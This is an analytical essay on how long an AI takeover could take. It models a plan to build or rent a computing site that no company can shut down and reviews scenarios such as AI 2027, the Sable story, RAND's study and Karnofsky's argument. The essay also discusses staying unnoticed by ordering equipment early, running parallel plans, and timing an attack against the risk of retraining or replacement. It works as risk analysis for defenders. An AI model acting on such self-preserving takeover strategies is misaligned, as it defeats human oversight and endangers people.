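An AI could take control and have people keep doing the work. Human rulers have always depended on farmers, soldiers and engineers, and Planned Obsolescence considers it plausible that AIs could hold power securely while people still did important physical jobs. Such an AI could also make people build the robots that later replace them. A government can fall before the economy doubles, so growth rates are a poor guide to how soon an AI takeover could happen.

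Growth matters more if the AI plans to win by making more weapons than anyone else. If its factories start with 1 percent of a rival's output and double their output every year while the rival's stays the same, they need about 6.6 years to catch up. An AI that took over an existing army's command system would not have to outproduce its rival, though it would still need soldiers or machines that obeyed it.

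Depending on people also makes an AI easier to resist. Workers can strike, break things or do their jobs badly, so an AI that needs millions of them has to keep most of them cooperative. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. If automation cut that number to a thousand, the AI might be able to pay or threaten enough of them to keep itself running, even if everyone else refused to help.

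## How much of a takeover plan could faster thinking shorten?

Suppose an AI wants a computing site that it controls, so that no company can switch it off. In the example below, a planner thinking at human speed needs 29 months to get one. An AI that thinks 100 times faster needs 24.5 months. Thinking makes up more than a quarter of the work, but the plan finishes only 1.18 times as fast.

### One plan, worked through

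All the durations are illustrative. The 18-month wait for equipment is optimistic, since buyers wait an average of 128 weeks (more than 29 months) for a power transformer. Each thinking share is a guess at the part of that step that faster thinking could shorten.

| Step | Months | Thinking share | Can start after | Finishes in month, human speed | Finishes in month, 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
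| Design | 6 | 100% | – | 6 | 0.1 |
| Setting up companies | 2 | 0% | – | 2 | 2 |
| Raising money | 4 | 50% | Companies | 6 | 4.0 |
| Permits | 8 | 25% | Design, companies | 14 | 8.0 |
| Equipment order | 18 | 0% | Design, money | 24 | 22.0 |
| Shipping | 1 | 0% | Equipment | 25 | 23.0 |
| Building | 12 | 25% | Permits, money | 26 | 17.1 |
| Commissioning | 3 | 50% | Shipping, building | 29 | 24.5 |

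At human speed, the critical path is design, permits, construction and commissioning, which take 29 months in total. The equipment arrives in month 25, a month before the building is ready, so the equipment order has one month of slack.

Faster thinking shortens every step on that path. Design takes about two days, and the building is ready in month 17 instead of month 26. But the AI still has to set up companies and raise money before it can order equipment, and the order still takes 18 months. The equipment arrives in month 23, six months after the building is finished. The critical path now consists of setting up companies, raising money, and ordering, shipping and commissioning the equipment.

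Amdahl's law gives a higher speed-up if one simply adds up the work. The eight steps total 54 months, of which 14.5 are thinking, so p is 0.27 and the formula gives 1.36. Applying it to the original critical path, where thinking takes 12.5 of the 29 months, gives 1.74. Both figures include the five months the AI saves on permits and building, but most of that saving doesn't shorten the plan because the site still has to wait for equipment.

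Most of the time saved comes from modest increases in speed. An AI that thinks twice as fast as people finishes the plan in 26.3 months, and one that thinks ten times as fast finishes in 24.9. Going from 100 times human speed to infinite speed saves one more day.

The AI could instead use its speed to improve the design. It can't order equipment until the money arrives in month 4, so it could spend those four months designing without delaying anything. At 100 times human speed, that is more than 33 years of design work. A better design might need less equipment or prevent a mistake during commissioning, which could save more time than finishing the drawings early.

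### Which guesses matter?

Some of the thinking shares don't affect the result. If faster thinking couldn't shorten permits or construction, the building would be ready in month 22, still before the equipment, so the plan would take the same 24.5 months.

The share of fundraising that is thinking matters more, because the AI can't order the equipment until it has the money. The plan takes 26.5 months if faster thinking doesn't help the AI raise money, and 22.6 months if raising money is all thinking. The earlier evidence on payments and sales suggests that the true share is closer to zero than to 100%, at least for an AI that has to earn the money honestly.

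The wait for equipment matters most:

| Equipment wait | Plan at human speed | Plan 100 times faster | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 29 months | 18.6 months | 1.56 |
| 12 months | 29 months | 18.6 months | 1.56 |
| 18 months | 29 months | 24.5 months | 1.18 |
| 128 weeks | 39.5 months | 36.0 months | 1.10 |

Cutting the equipment wait from 18 months to 12 saves the fast AI six months but saves a human planner nothing, because the human's building isn't ready any sooner. Cutting the wait further, to six months, helps neither of them, because permits and construction are on the critical path again. A fast thinker therefore has more reason than a slow one to look for equipment it can get sooner, or for a plan that doesn't need that equipment.

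### How long do published scenarios take?

Few people have published this kind of calculation for a takeover. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that almost nobody estimates how long advanced AI would take to develop particular technologies. The best-known takeover scenarios are stories, with dates chosen partly to make the events easy to follow.

Two of them give enough dates to check. One is the worse of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario. The other is the story of an AI called Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells in detail. A 2025 study by the research organisation RAND asked whether AI could cause human extinction. It gives no total time, judging by its lead scientist's account in Scientific American's *Could AI Really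 Kill Off Humans?*

| Scenario | Total time | Main slow steps | Who carries them out | Do the durations fit the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 3 months until people lose control, about 33 until extinction | Building factories and robots | People directed by AI, then robots | The doubling time does, but the first robots seem to come too soon |
| Sable, as retold by SuperSummary | 3 years to superintelligence, with no date for extinction | Gathering resources, replacing workers, understanding its own mind | Deceived or paid people, then robots | The early steps mostly do, the later ones don't |
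| RAND study, as described by Scientific American | None given | Gaining control of physical systems, staying hidden, surviving without people | People the AI persuades, then machines | There are no durations to check |

### AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI called Agent-4 appears in September 2027 and thinks about 50 times as fast as people. It designs a successor, Agent-5, which by mid-2028 thinks about 200 times as fast as people. In mid-2030, an AI that inherits the goals of both Agent-5 and a Chinese rival kills nearly everyone. At 200 times human speed, the two years from mid-2028 to mid-2030 would allow as much thinking as a person could do in 400 years.

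Computing power limits even the software research in AI 2027. About 300,000 copies of Agent-4 speed up progress in AI methods only about 50-fold, because they can't run all their experiments. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes such bottlenecks to AI progress from bottlenecks to automation, like regulation and the time needed to build factories. Agent-4 and its successor get past the bottlenecks to AI progress in months, and automation takes up most of the remaining time.

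Governments help with the second kind by creating special zones for factories and waiving regulations there. Investors provide trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs work in the zones. Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones are making a million robots a month.

A million robots a month is 12 million a year. If the robots are humanoids, that figure is hard to reconcile with Denain and Rivière's estimates. They assume production of about 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027, so output would have to grow 60-fold in one year. Their fastest wartime projection is about fivefold growth, and their ambitious case for the end of 2030 is only 5 to 10 million a year. But *AI 2027* mentions a variety of robots, and if small drones count, manufacturers were already making more than a million a month in 2025.

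The scenario assumes that superintelligent planning would let industry convert about five times as fast as it did in the Second World War. If thinking 200 times faster were the only cause, Amdahl's law would put p, the share of the wartime conversion time that faster thinking could shorten, at about 0.80. That seems high for building factories and installing machines. The scenario also assumes better robot designs and fewer regulations, which could account for part of the speedup.

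Its later growth rate is easier to defend. It estimates that the robot economy would double in about a year if it had to supply itself, and faster while it could still buy from the human economy. It notes that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. That comparison leaves out the mines, steel mills and parts suppliers the factory depends on, but Binder's calculation includes suppliers and reaches a similar doubling time.

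The 33 months are not meant as a minimum. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but it waits for a more reliable plan because people might still be able to "pull the plug". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives 2030 as the earliest date for the attack because by then the AI has automated enough of the economy to survive without people.

The calendar dates are less certain than the intervals between them. By the time the scenario came out, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had already moved his median estimate from 2027 to 2028 for the burst of AI progress that starts the story. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* credits the team with predicting how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026. That success supports the software part of the forecast, but it is little evidence of how fast anyone can build a robot factory.

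### The Sable story

Sable starts with a 16-hour overnight run on 200,000 chips. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's estimate that a person would need 14,000 years to think as many thoughts. Most of that number comes from using many chips at once. Each chip produces 100 units of thought a second. If each unit is worth one English word, that is only 30 times the book's human rate of 200 words a minute, so a single line of thought would get through about 30 human days of thinking overnight. The book's Sable can combine many chips' work into one mind, which would make the run more productive, though some thoughts would still have to wait for others.

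After a company releases Sable to its customers, Sable steals a copy of itself and gets access to 2,000 chips. It spends two months gathering money and human helpers. After another three months, rival AIs become its main concern, and it sabotages the companies developing them. These steps are fairly quick because Sable uses computers that already exist and doesn't wait to earn money honestly. Five months seems possible for an AI that is good at fraud and doesn't get caught, given how quickly thieves have moved large sums.

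Sable then causes a pandemic. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the world's people have died. A year after that, the disease returns, and factories start making humanoid robots to replace dead workers. A year later, people are still dying and robots are still replacing them.

Replacing that many workers would take much longer. A tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people, of whom perhaps 350 million have jobs. If each robot works around the clock and replaces four people, replacing them all would take nearly 90 million robots. At 10 million a year, building them would take about nine years, even if the pandemic doesn't disrupt the factories. Sable could keep itself running with far fewer. If 40 million people do the work that AI systems depend on, 10 million robots might be enough, provided they could do those jobs. In the story, people also work beside the robots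 throughout, so the robots don't have to replace everyone.

The last delay is mostly a research problem. Three years after it first appeared, Sable understands its own mind well enough to improve itself without changing its goals, and it quickly becomes superintelligent. It then develops molecular factories in about a week.

That week has the least support of any duration in the story. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that very fast minds would find ways to wait less for experiments. For example, such minds could sometimes skip the tests and build a device that works if any of their ten best guesses is right. If one is, this could save several rounds of experiments. The page gives no reason to expect that a week would be enough for the remaining work.

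Yudkowsky and Soares don't regard three years as a minimum either. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they say they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" because a faster one would have felt less plausible to readers. They think Sable could have become superintelligent almost immediately if its makers had told it to improve itself. The story is therefore poor evidence about how long a takeover must take, and in the book they present only its ending as a real prediction.

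### The RAND study

The RAND team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. It examined nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The lead scientist, Michael Vermeer, writes that it would be very hard, though not impossible, for an AI to cause extinction.

An AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and the ability to carry on without people. The last two depend heavily on time, but Vermeer doesn't estimate how long the AI would have to hide or how long its machines would have to last.

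Vermeer estimates that making Earth uninhabitable through warming would take a few hundred megatons of very strong greenhouse gases, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year. If the total were 300 megatons, an industry a tenth the size of the plastics industry would need about seven years to make it. International monitors would have most of that time to notice, and the planet would take more time to warm after that.

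Extinction is also a harder goal than takeover. An AI could control governments and armies while many people were still alive, so the obstacles RAND describes to extinction don't set a minimum time for losing control. In the discussion under *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, one commenter points out that an AI that had secured control wouldn't need to hurry and could take centuries over whatever it did next.

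### How much warning would people need?

A delay protects people only if they notice the danger and act before it ends. By Yudkowsky's yardstick, governments react in weeks or months and individuals in minutes or seconds. In the computing-site example, how much time is left depends on what gives the plan away:

| First sign people recognise | Months left at human speed | Months left at 100 times human speed | Months left if the fast AI delays permits and building |
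|---|---|---|---|
| Permit application | 23 | 22.5 | 16.6 |
| Start of building | 15 | 16.5 | 10.5 |
| Arrival of equipment | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The fast AI starts building earlier, which gives people slightly more warning if they are watching construction sites. But it has six months of slack on permits and building, so it could start both later without delaying the end of the plan. If people recognise the danger only when the equipment arrives, they have 1.5 months left instead of four, even though the whole plan is only 1.18 times as fast.

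A government that needs a month to act could still stop the plan at that point, while one that needs three months would be too late. If the warning were a permit application, both would have plenty of time. But thousands of ordinary companies file similar applications, so someone would have to realise who is behind this one.

Sable's run lasts 16 hours. That is too little time for a government to stop it, but an engineer who understood what was happening could have ended it in minutes. The engineers don't benefit from that time because the warning system fails to recognise Sable's new way of thinking, and they look at the results only in the morning.

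In *AI 2027*, people do get a warning. In August 2027, officials agree to set up an emergency shutdown system for data centres. The following month, researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and in October a newspaper publishes their concerns. The company's oversight committee then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, partly because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. December is probably the last month when people could keep control, so the two and a half years of factory building come too late to help. People have about three months to respond, which should be enough for a shutdown, but they can't agree that one is necessary.

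Sable's pandemic gets a much bigger response, and part of that response helps Sable. People use every available AI chip to run a smaller version of Sable that designs treatments, and they stop resisting automation because workers are scarce. They notice the disease but don't find out who caused it. More time would help them only if they used some of it to find out.

People could also use AI to respond faster. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that a world with cures for cancer and ageing by 2029 would also have much better defences than today's. This is a fair objection to any scenario that gives new technology only to the attacker. But defenders have slow steps too. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took two days to design and almost a year to reach authorisation. Defenders would also need AI they could trust, but in *AI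 2027*, Agent-5 is already helping to run the defences, and the Chinese AI has secretly agreed to cooperate with it.

Switching off a data centre takes far less work than making a vaccine, if people still control the switch. Clara Collier argues in the discussion under *Contra Collier on IABIED* that AIs could outperform human experts and still be unable to take over on their own, and that over a wide range of ability, the outcome would depend on how people and other AIs responded. If she is right, cutting a government's reaction time from three months to one month could matter more than adding three months to the AI's plan, because a quicker government can also stop plans that nobody predicted.

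Recognising the deadline may be the hardest part. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that on an ordinary day the world could pass the point at which AIs would succeed in removing people from control, even if factories were still years from completion and the AIs had not tried anything yet.

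## Can a fast planner choose a plan without the slow steps?

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed plan, but a planner can sometimes reach the same goal by a different plan that avoids a slow step. This is called plan substitution. For example, an AI that rents a computing site instead of building one, and finds equipment in stock, could have the site running in 8.5 months instead of 24.5. Plan substitution can save much more time than faster thinking, although the quicker plan often delivers less than the original.

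### Renting instead of building

Suppose the AI leases a building that already has permits and a power supply, rather than constructing the site in the earlier example. The remaining equipment takes 2 months to obtain instead of 18, and the other steps stay the same.

| Plan | Human speed | 100 times faster | Saved by thinking faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a site | 29 months | 24.5 months | 4.5 months |
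| Rent a site | 12 months | 8.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Saved by renting | 17 months | 16 months | |

Together, the two changes save 20.5 months. Renting accounts for 16 or 17 of them, depending on which change one counts first.

Renting a finished building saves a fast AI time only if the building comes with the transformers and other items that take longest to buy. If the AI still had to wait 18 months for equipment, it would need 24.5 months, the same as before, because permits and construction were not delaying it.

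People can rent buildings too, as xAI did when it put its first Colossus data centre in a vacant factory. An AI's advantage would be in finding such options, because it could contact every landlord and equipment dealer in the country on the same day and compare thousands of plans while it waited for answers. But every data-centre company wants sites that already have power, so the best ones may be taken.

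Having money ready also matters more when the plan is short. An AI that already had a company and the funds could finish in 4.6 months instead of 8.5, but a human planner with the same head start would still need 12, because the design takes six months anyway.

However, the AI's goal was a site that no company could switch off, and a landlord can lock the doors or cut the power. Renting provides the computers sooner but only part of that independence.

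### Using what already exists

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, argues in Astral Codex Ten that superintelligent AIs could start by buying existing car factories, because investors would give them enough money. In 2025, OpenAI was already worth more than all American car makers combined, excluding Tesla.

Alexander's historical example is Willow Run, the bomber factory that the US government asked Ford to build in the Second World War. Three years after the request, the factory was producing a bomber an hour. Ford had almost unlimited money and government support, and it already knew how to build and staff factories. *AI 2027* assumes that a superintelligence could manage a similar change in one year, though Alexander himself doubts it.

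Taking over a working factory could save years, because it comes with staff and suppliers who know how to run it. But those people may object to what the new owner wants to make, and someone still has to convert the machines, which took Ford most of a year in Louisville.

How much an AI could use at short notice depends partly on how well it spots opportunities. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes writes about "free energy", meaning opportunities to gain power that nobody has used or closed off. Examples include profitable trades that no one has made, and chips that are poorly secured or cheap to rent. A superintelligence may find a great deal of free energy where a person would find none. Listing the slow steps in human plans therefore can't rule out a quick plan that no human has thought of.

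Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, has suggested that trustworthy AIs could use up the available opportunities first, for example by fixing security holes or renting the spare chips themselves. Byrnes doubts this would be enough. He expects a new kind of AI to go from nearly useless to far beyond human ability within two years, and thinks each big jump in ability would open up opportunities that weaker AIs had missed. If ability rises more gradually than he expects, defenders have more time to remove those opportunities.

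### Staying with digital steps

Fast thinking helps most with plans carried out entirely on computers, because they don't have to wait for deliveries. Some digital steps are within reach, since Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed in 2026 that their AI agents had entered real companies' systems during tests. But anything an AI gains this way stays on machines that other people own and can unplug. Owners can also cancel accounts and restore backups, sometimes within hours. If an AI takes over a company's systems in a day and the company could recover them in two, the AI gains lasting power only if nobody responds in time, or if it uses those two days to get something that is harder to take away.

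A purely digital plan also gives an AI physical force only where machines or people already take orders by computer. An AI might use such a plan to gain money, information or more copies of itself, and then face the usual delays when it tried to use them to get robots.

### Starting early, or trying several plans at once

An AI that can't avoid a slow step can start it sooner. If it ordered the site's equipment 16 months before it was otherwise ready to order, only 2 months of the 18-month wait would remain once it was ready, the same as if the equipment had been in stock. The full wait is still 18 months, but most of it passes before the AI has done anything that looks hostile. However, the AI needs the money sooner, and anyone who becomes suspicious during that time can find the order on record.

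Running several plans at once can shorten the wait when the AI doesn't know which plan will be quickest. Suppose each of three plans is equally likely to take 6, 12 or 24 months. Any one plan takes 14 months on average. If the AI runs all three and their delays are independent, the first finishes in 8.2 months on average.

Pursuing three plans costs more than pursuing one and gives people more chances to notice what is happening. If each plan independently has a 20 percent chance of alerting someone, the chance that at least one of them will is 49 percent. The plans may also share delays. For example, if all three need a large transformer, all three will be late when transformers are scarce.

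### Letting people do the building

The AI could also leave the slow steps to people who would take them anyway. Companies build data centres and robots to make money, and armies buy drones to defend their countries. A misaligned AI could wait until they had finished and then try to take control.

Holden Karnofsky develops this idea in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He sets superintelligence aside and asks what AIs of roughly human ability could do if they worked together against people.

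Training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumes 10^30 calculations to train the first human-level AI, which he imagines arriving around 2036, and 10^14 calculations a second to run one copy. The computing used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is the same as running about 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would equal about 6 percent of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to rent hardware for more copies. If running a copy took 100 times as much computing, there would be only 3 million at first, still more than almost any company employs.

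Karnofsky then expects people to put AIs into companies, robots and weapons because it is profitable. He expects the AIs to mostly behave well during this time, and compares them to a population that avoids hopeless local revolts until it has a real chance of winning.

The AIs' main weakness is that people could shut down the sites that house most of the servers. So the AIs need at least one secure base, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". They might get one through human allies who own the property on paper, by misleading a company about what its servers are doing, or by making a deal with a government. From there they could earn money, expand, and build or take over military equipment until they could defeat everyone else.

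Keeping AI scarce might not prevent this. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who described a world where people run only a few human-level AIs as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". An escaped AI would have plenty of spare computing power to rent.

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025), Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues similarly warn that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. They recommend designing robots for safety from the beginning and favouring specialised machines over general-purpose ones. Following that advice would make this kind of plan substitution less useful, because an AI that took over a million robot lawnmowers couldn't use them to run a power station.

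Karnofsky makes a good case that a takeover need not require superhuman intelligence or a secret robot factory, but he gives no durations. A first headquarters might take less than a year if it resembled the rented site, but getting enough equipment to defeat the world's armies would take much longer unless people had already built it. Humanoid robots still need a lot of improvement.

The argument also assumes that the AIs coordinate, including many that people rely on for defence. If some stay loyal, defenders can find faster plans too. *My response to AI 2027* argues that if the world's strongest AI could turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then.

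### What an AI risks by waiting

Letting people build everything could take many years, and the AI might lose its chance in the meantime. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that receives a fixed reward in every period it keeps running. In each period, people have a 1 percent chance of shutting it down, and the AI values each reward 1 percent less for every period it has to wait. Cooperating forever is then worth about 50 periods' reward, while taking control immediately is worth 99, minus the AI's losses from the conflict. The AI therefore attacks unless those losses would exceed about 49 periods' reward.

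Waiting before an attack never helps in this model, because the attack always succeeds and delay only adds risk. But an AI that still lacks money and equipment might well fail. Suppose its chance of success is 10 percent today and rises by two percentage points a month, up to 90 percent. Each month it waits, it also risks being caught, retrained or replaced, any of which would permanently end its chances.

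| Monthly risk of losing the chance | Best time to act | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | After 40 months | 60% |
| 5% | After about 15 months | 19% |
| 20% | At once | 10% |

The numbers in this example are invented, and a failed attempt is counted as no worse for the AI than never getting to try. If failure is worse, the AI has more reason to wait. The example still shows why waiting suits an AI in a secure position. An AI that expects to lose its chance within a few months can't use a plan that depends on other people building things for years.

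Several things could raise the monthly risk. *Can the AI afford to wait* points out that further training might change an AI's goals, and that its developers might abandon it for a better model. The AI would have to weigh this "goal decay" against its improving odds, and might act while it was still weaker than people in many respects. A comment quoted in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* says that any model that sees replacement as death is "on death row by default".

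Models are replaced quickly. Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 by November, so a model could stop being its maker's newest before even the 8.5-month plan is finished. But old models may stay in use after newer ones are released, and an AI that expected its successor to share its goals would lose little by being replaced.

An AI may also misjudge all this. One commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait* expects some early AIs to act too soon and others to wait when they shouldn't. Another thinks that any AI with more than about a 5 percent chance of permanently taking control would reason fairly well. A third expects AIs that are weaker than the rest of the world combined to try other ways of getting what they want before risking a violent takeover.

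Rival AIs add to the pressure to act soon. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a fictional scenario, two misaligned AIs estimate that they have only a 10 percent chance of taking over. They act anyway, because an AI with more computing power would soon overtake them, and they end up negotiating a share of the universe's resources. Even these AIs find no quick way to make enough of the special chips needed to enforce the deal. Production takes nearly a year, so governments have to shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power for the first few months.

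People's own fears could make an AI act sooner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a security dilemma in which people fear that AI will gain the upper hand, while the AI expects them to try to shut it down. Better detection might therefore provoke an earlier attempt, but in the table it still helps people, because a higher monthly risk lowers the AI's overall chance of success.

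### Could an AI keep seized industry running?

Karnofsky's main scenario depends on people having spread AI and robots through the economy. Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive before that happens, in a world much like today's. Such an AI would have to rely on mines, power stations and factories that people run.

A reader who replied to Byrnes argued that this dependence makes a very fast takeover much harder. If an AI caused enough disruption to remove people from power, trade would break down and the electricity grid would fail within days or weeks. Robots and chips would then stop working, with no one to make spare parts. The reader thought that developing technology that didn't need long supply chains would take at least a year of real-world experiments, and that people could use that time to monitor and restrict AIs.

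Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which everyone dies, leaving one brilliant AI on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Solar panels can last 30 years, and chips reportedly last for decades. The robots could collect more panels and chips from empty buildings, and each extra chip would run another copy of the AI. Making new chips would take a long time, but the AI would have decades. It could also use simpler and slower methods than today's chip factories do, because it wouldn't have to compete on price.

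The reader had assumed that the AI would need the grid. Once Byrnes made clear that it wouldn't, the reader agreed that the AI could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

This is a reasonable argument that an AI might survive without a modern economy, if one chip is enough to run it and its robots can repair each other. The second assumption looks weaker, because robots that can fix their own hands and motors don't seem to exist yet, and with only two robots, a fault that disabled both in the first month would end the plan. The example also starts after everyone has died, so it doesn't show how the AI would defeat living people with working factories.

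Byrnes also pointed out that Stalin took control of a country without superhuman intelligence. The reader replied that Stalin waited a long time, already held a powerful post and took over a state that other people had organised. An AI could take power similarly by keeping existing institutions running, provided people kept obeying it.

Another reader thought a hostile AI would need human approval until it had automated the economy, and expected it to get that approval by offering wealth and better medicine. That seems more plausible than a sudden seizure of industry, but the AI would again get mines and factories only at roughly the pace people could build them.

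### What would show that a quick plan exists?

Whether an AI can avoid most of the waiting depends on what it wants:

| Goal | Waits that are hard to avoid | Evidence that a quick plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| Run copies outside its developer's control | Few, if it can rent servers | In supervised tests, agents keep copies running for weeks while people try to stop them |
| Hold a site that nobody can switch off | Equipment, power and protection | Buyers can get such sites in weeks, and authorities need longer than that to shut one down |
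| Control a government or army that people still run | Gaining access and trust | Most orders already pass through one AI system, and exercises show that people can't quickly manage without it |
| Survive without people | Robots, repairs, power and new chips | Power stations and chip factories run for months with nobody on site |

The first goal is the most likely to have a quick plan because it needs the fewest physical steps. The last is the least likely today. Cotra wants a count of the people AI systems still depend on, which would help track how this changes. In her debate with Lee, she also asks for a detailed map of the machines and power plants involved.

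The wait for control of a government is harder to judge. A country could give an AI system access to its army within months, without building anything new, so this wait might shrink much faster than the wait for robots. It would also depend on decisions that people can change. If the only quick plan depends on one command system, people can block the plan by keeping that system under human control.

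How long the quickest plan takes also affects which AIs would have a reason to try it. An AI that cares only about finishing a task by Friday gains nothing from a plan that takes 8.5 months. If someone found a way to do the same thing in a day, many more AIs might have a reason to try it.

The most direct evidence that a planner can avoid the slow steps would be a complete quick plan that estimates how long every step takes, with estimates that people who do that work find realistic. But anyone who found a convincing plan of this kind would have good reason not to publish it, so the lack of a published one is only weak evidence that none exists.
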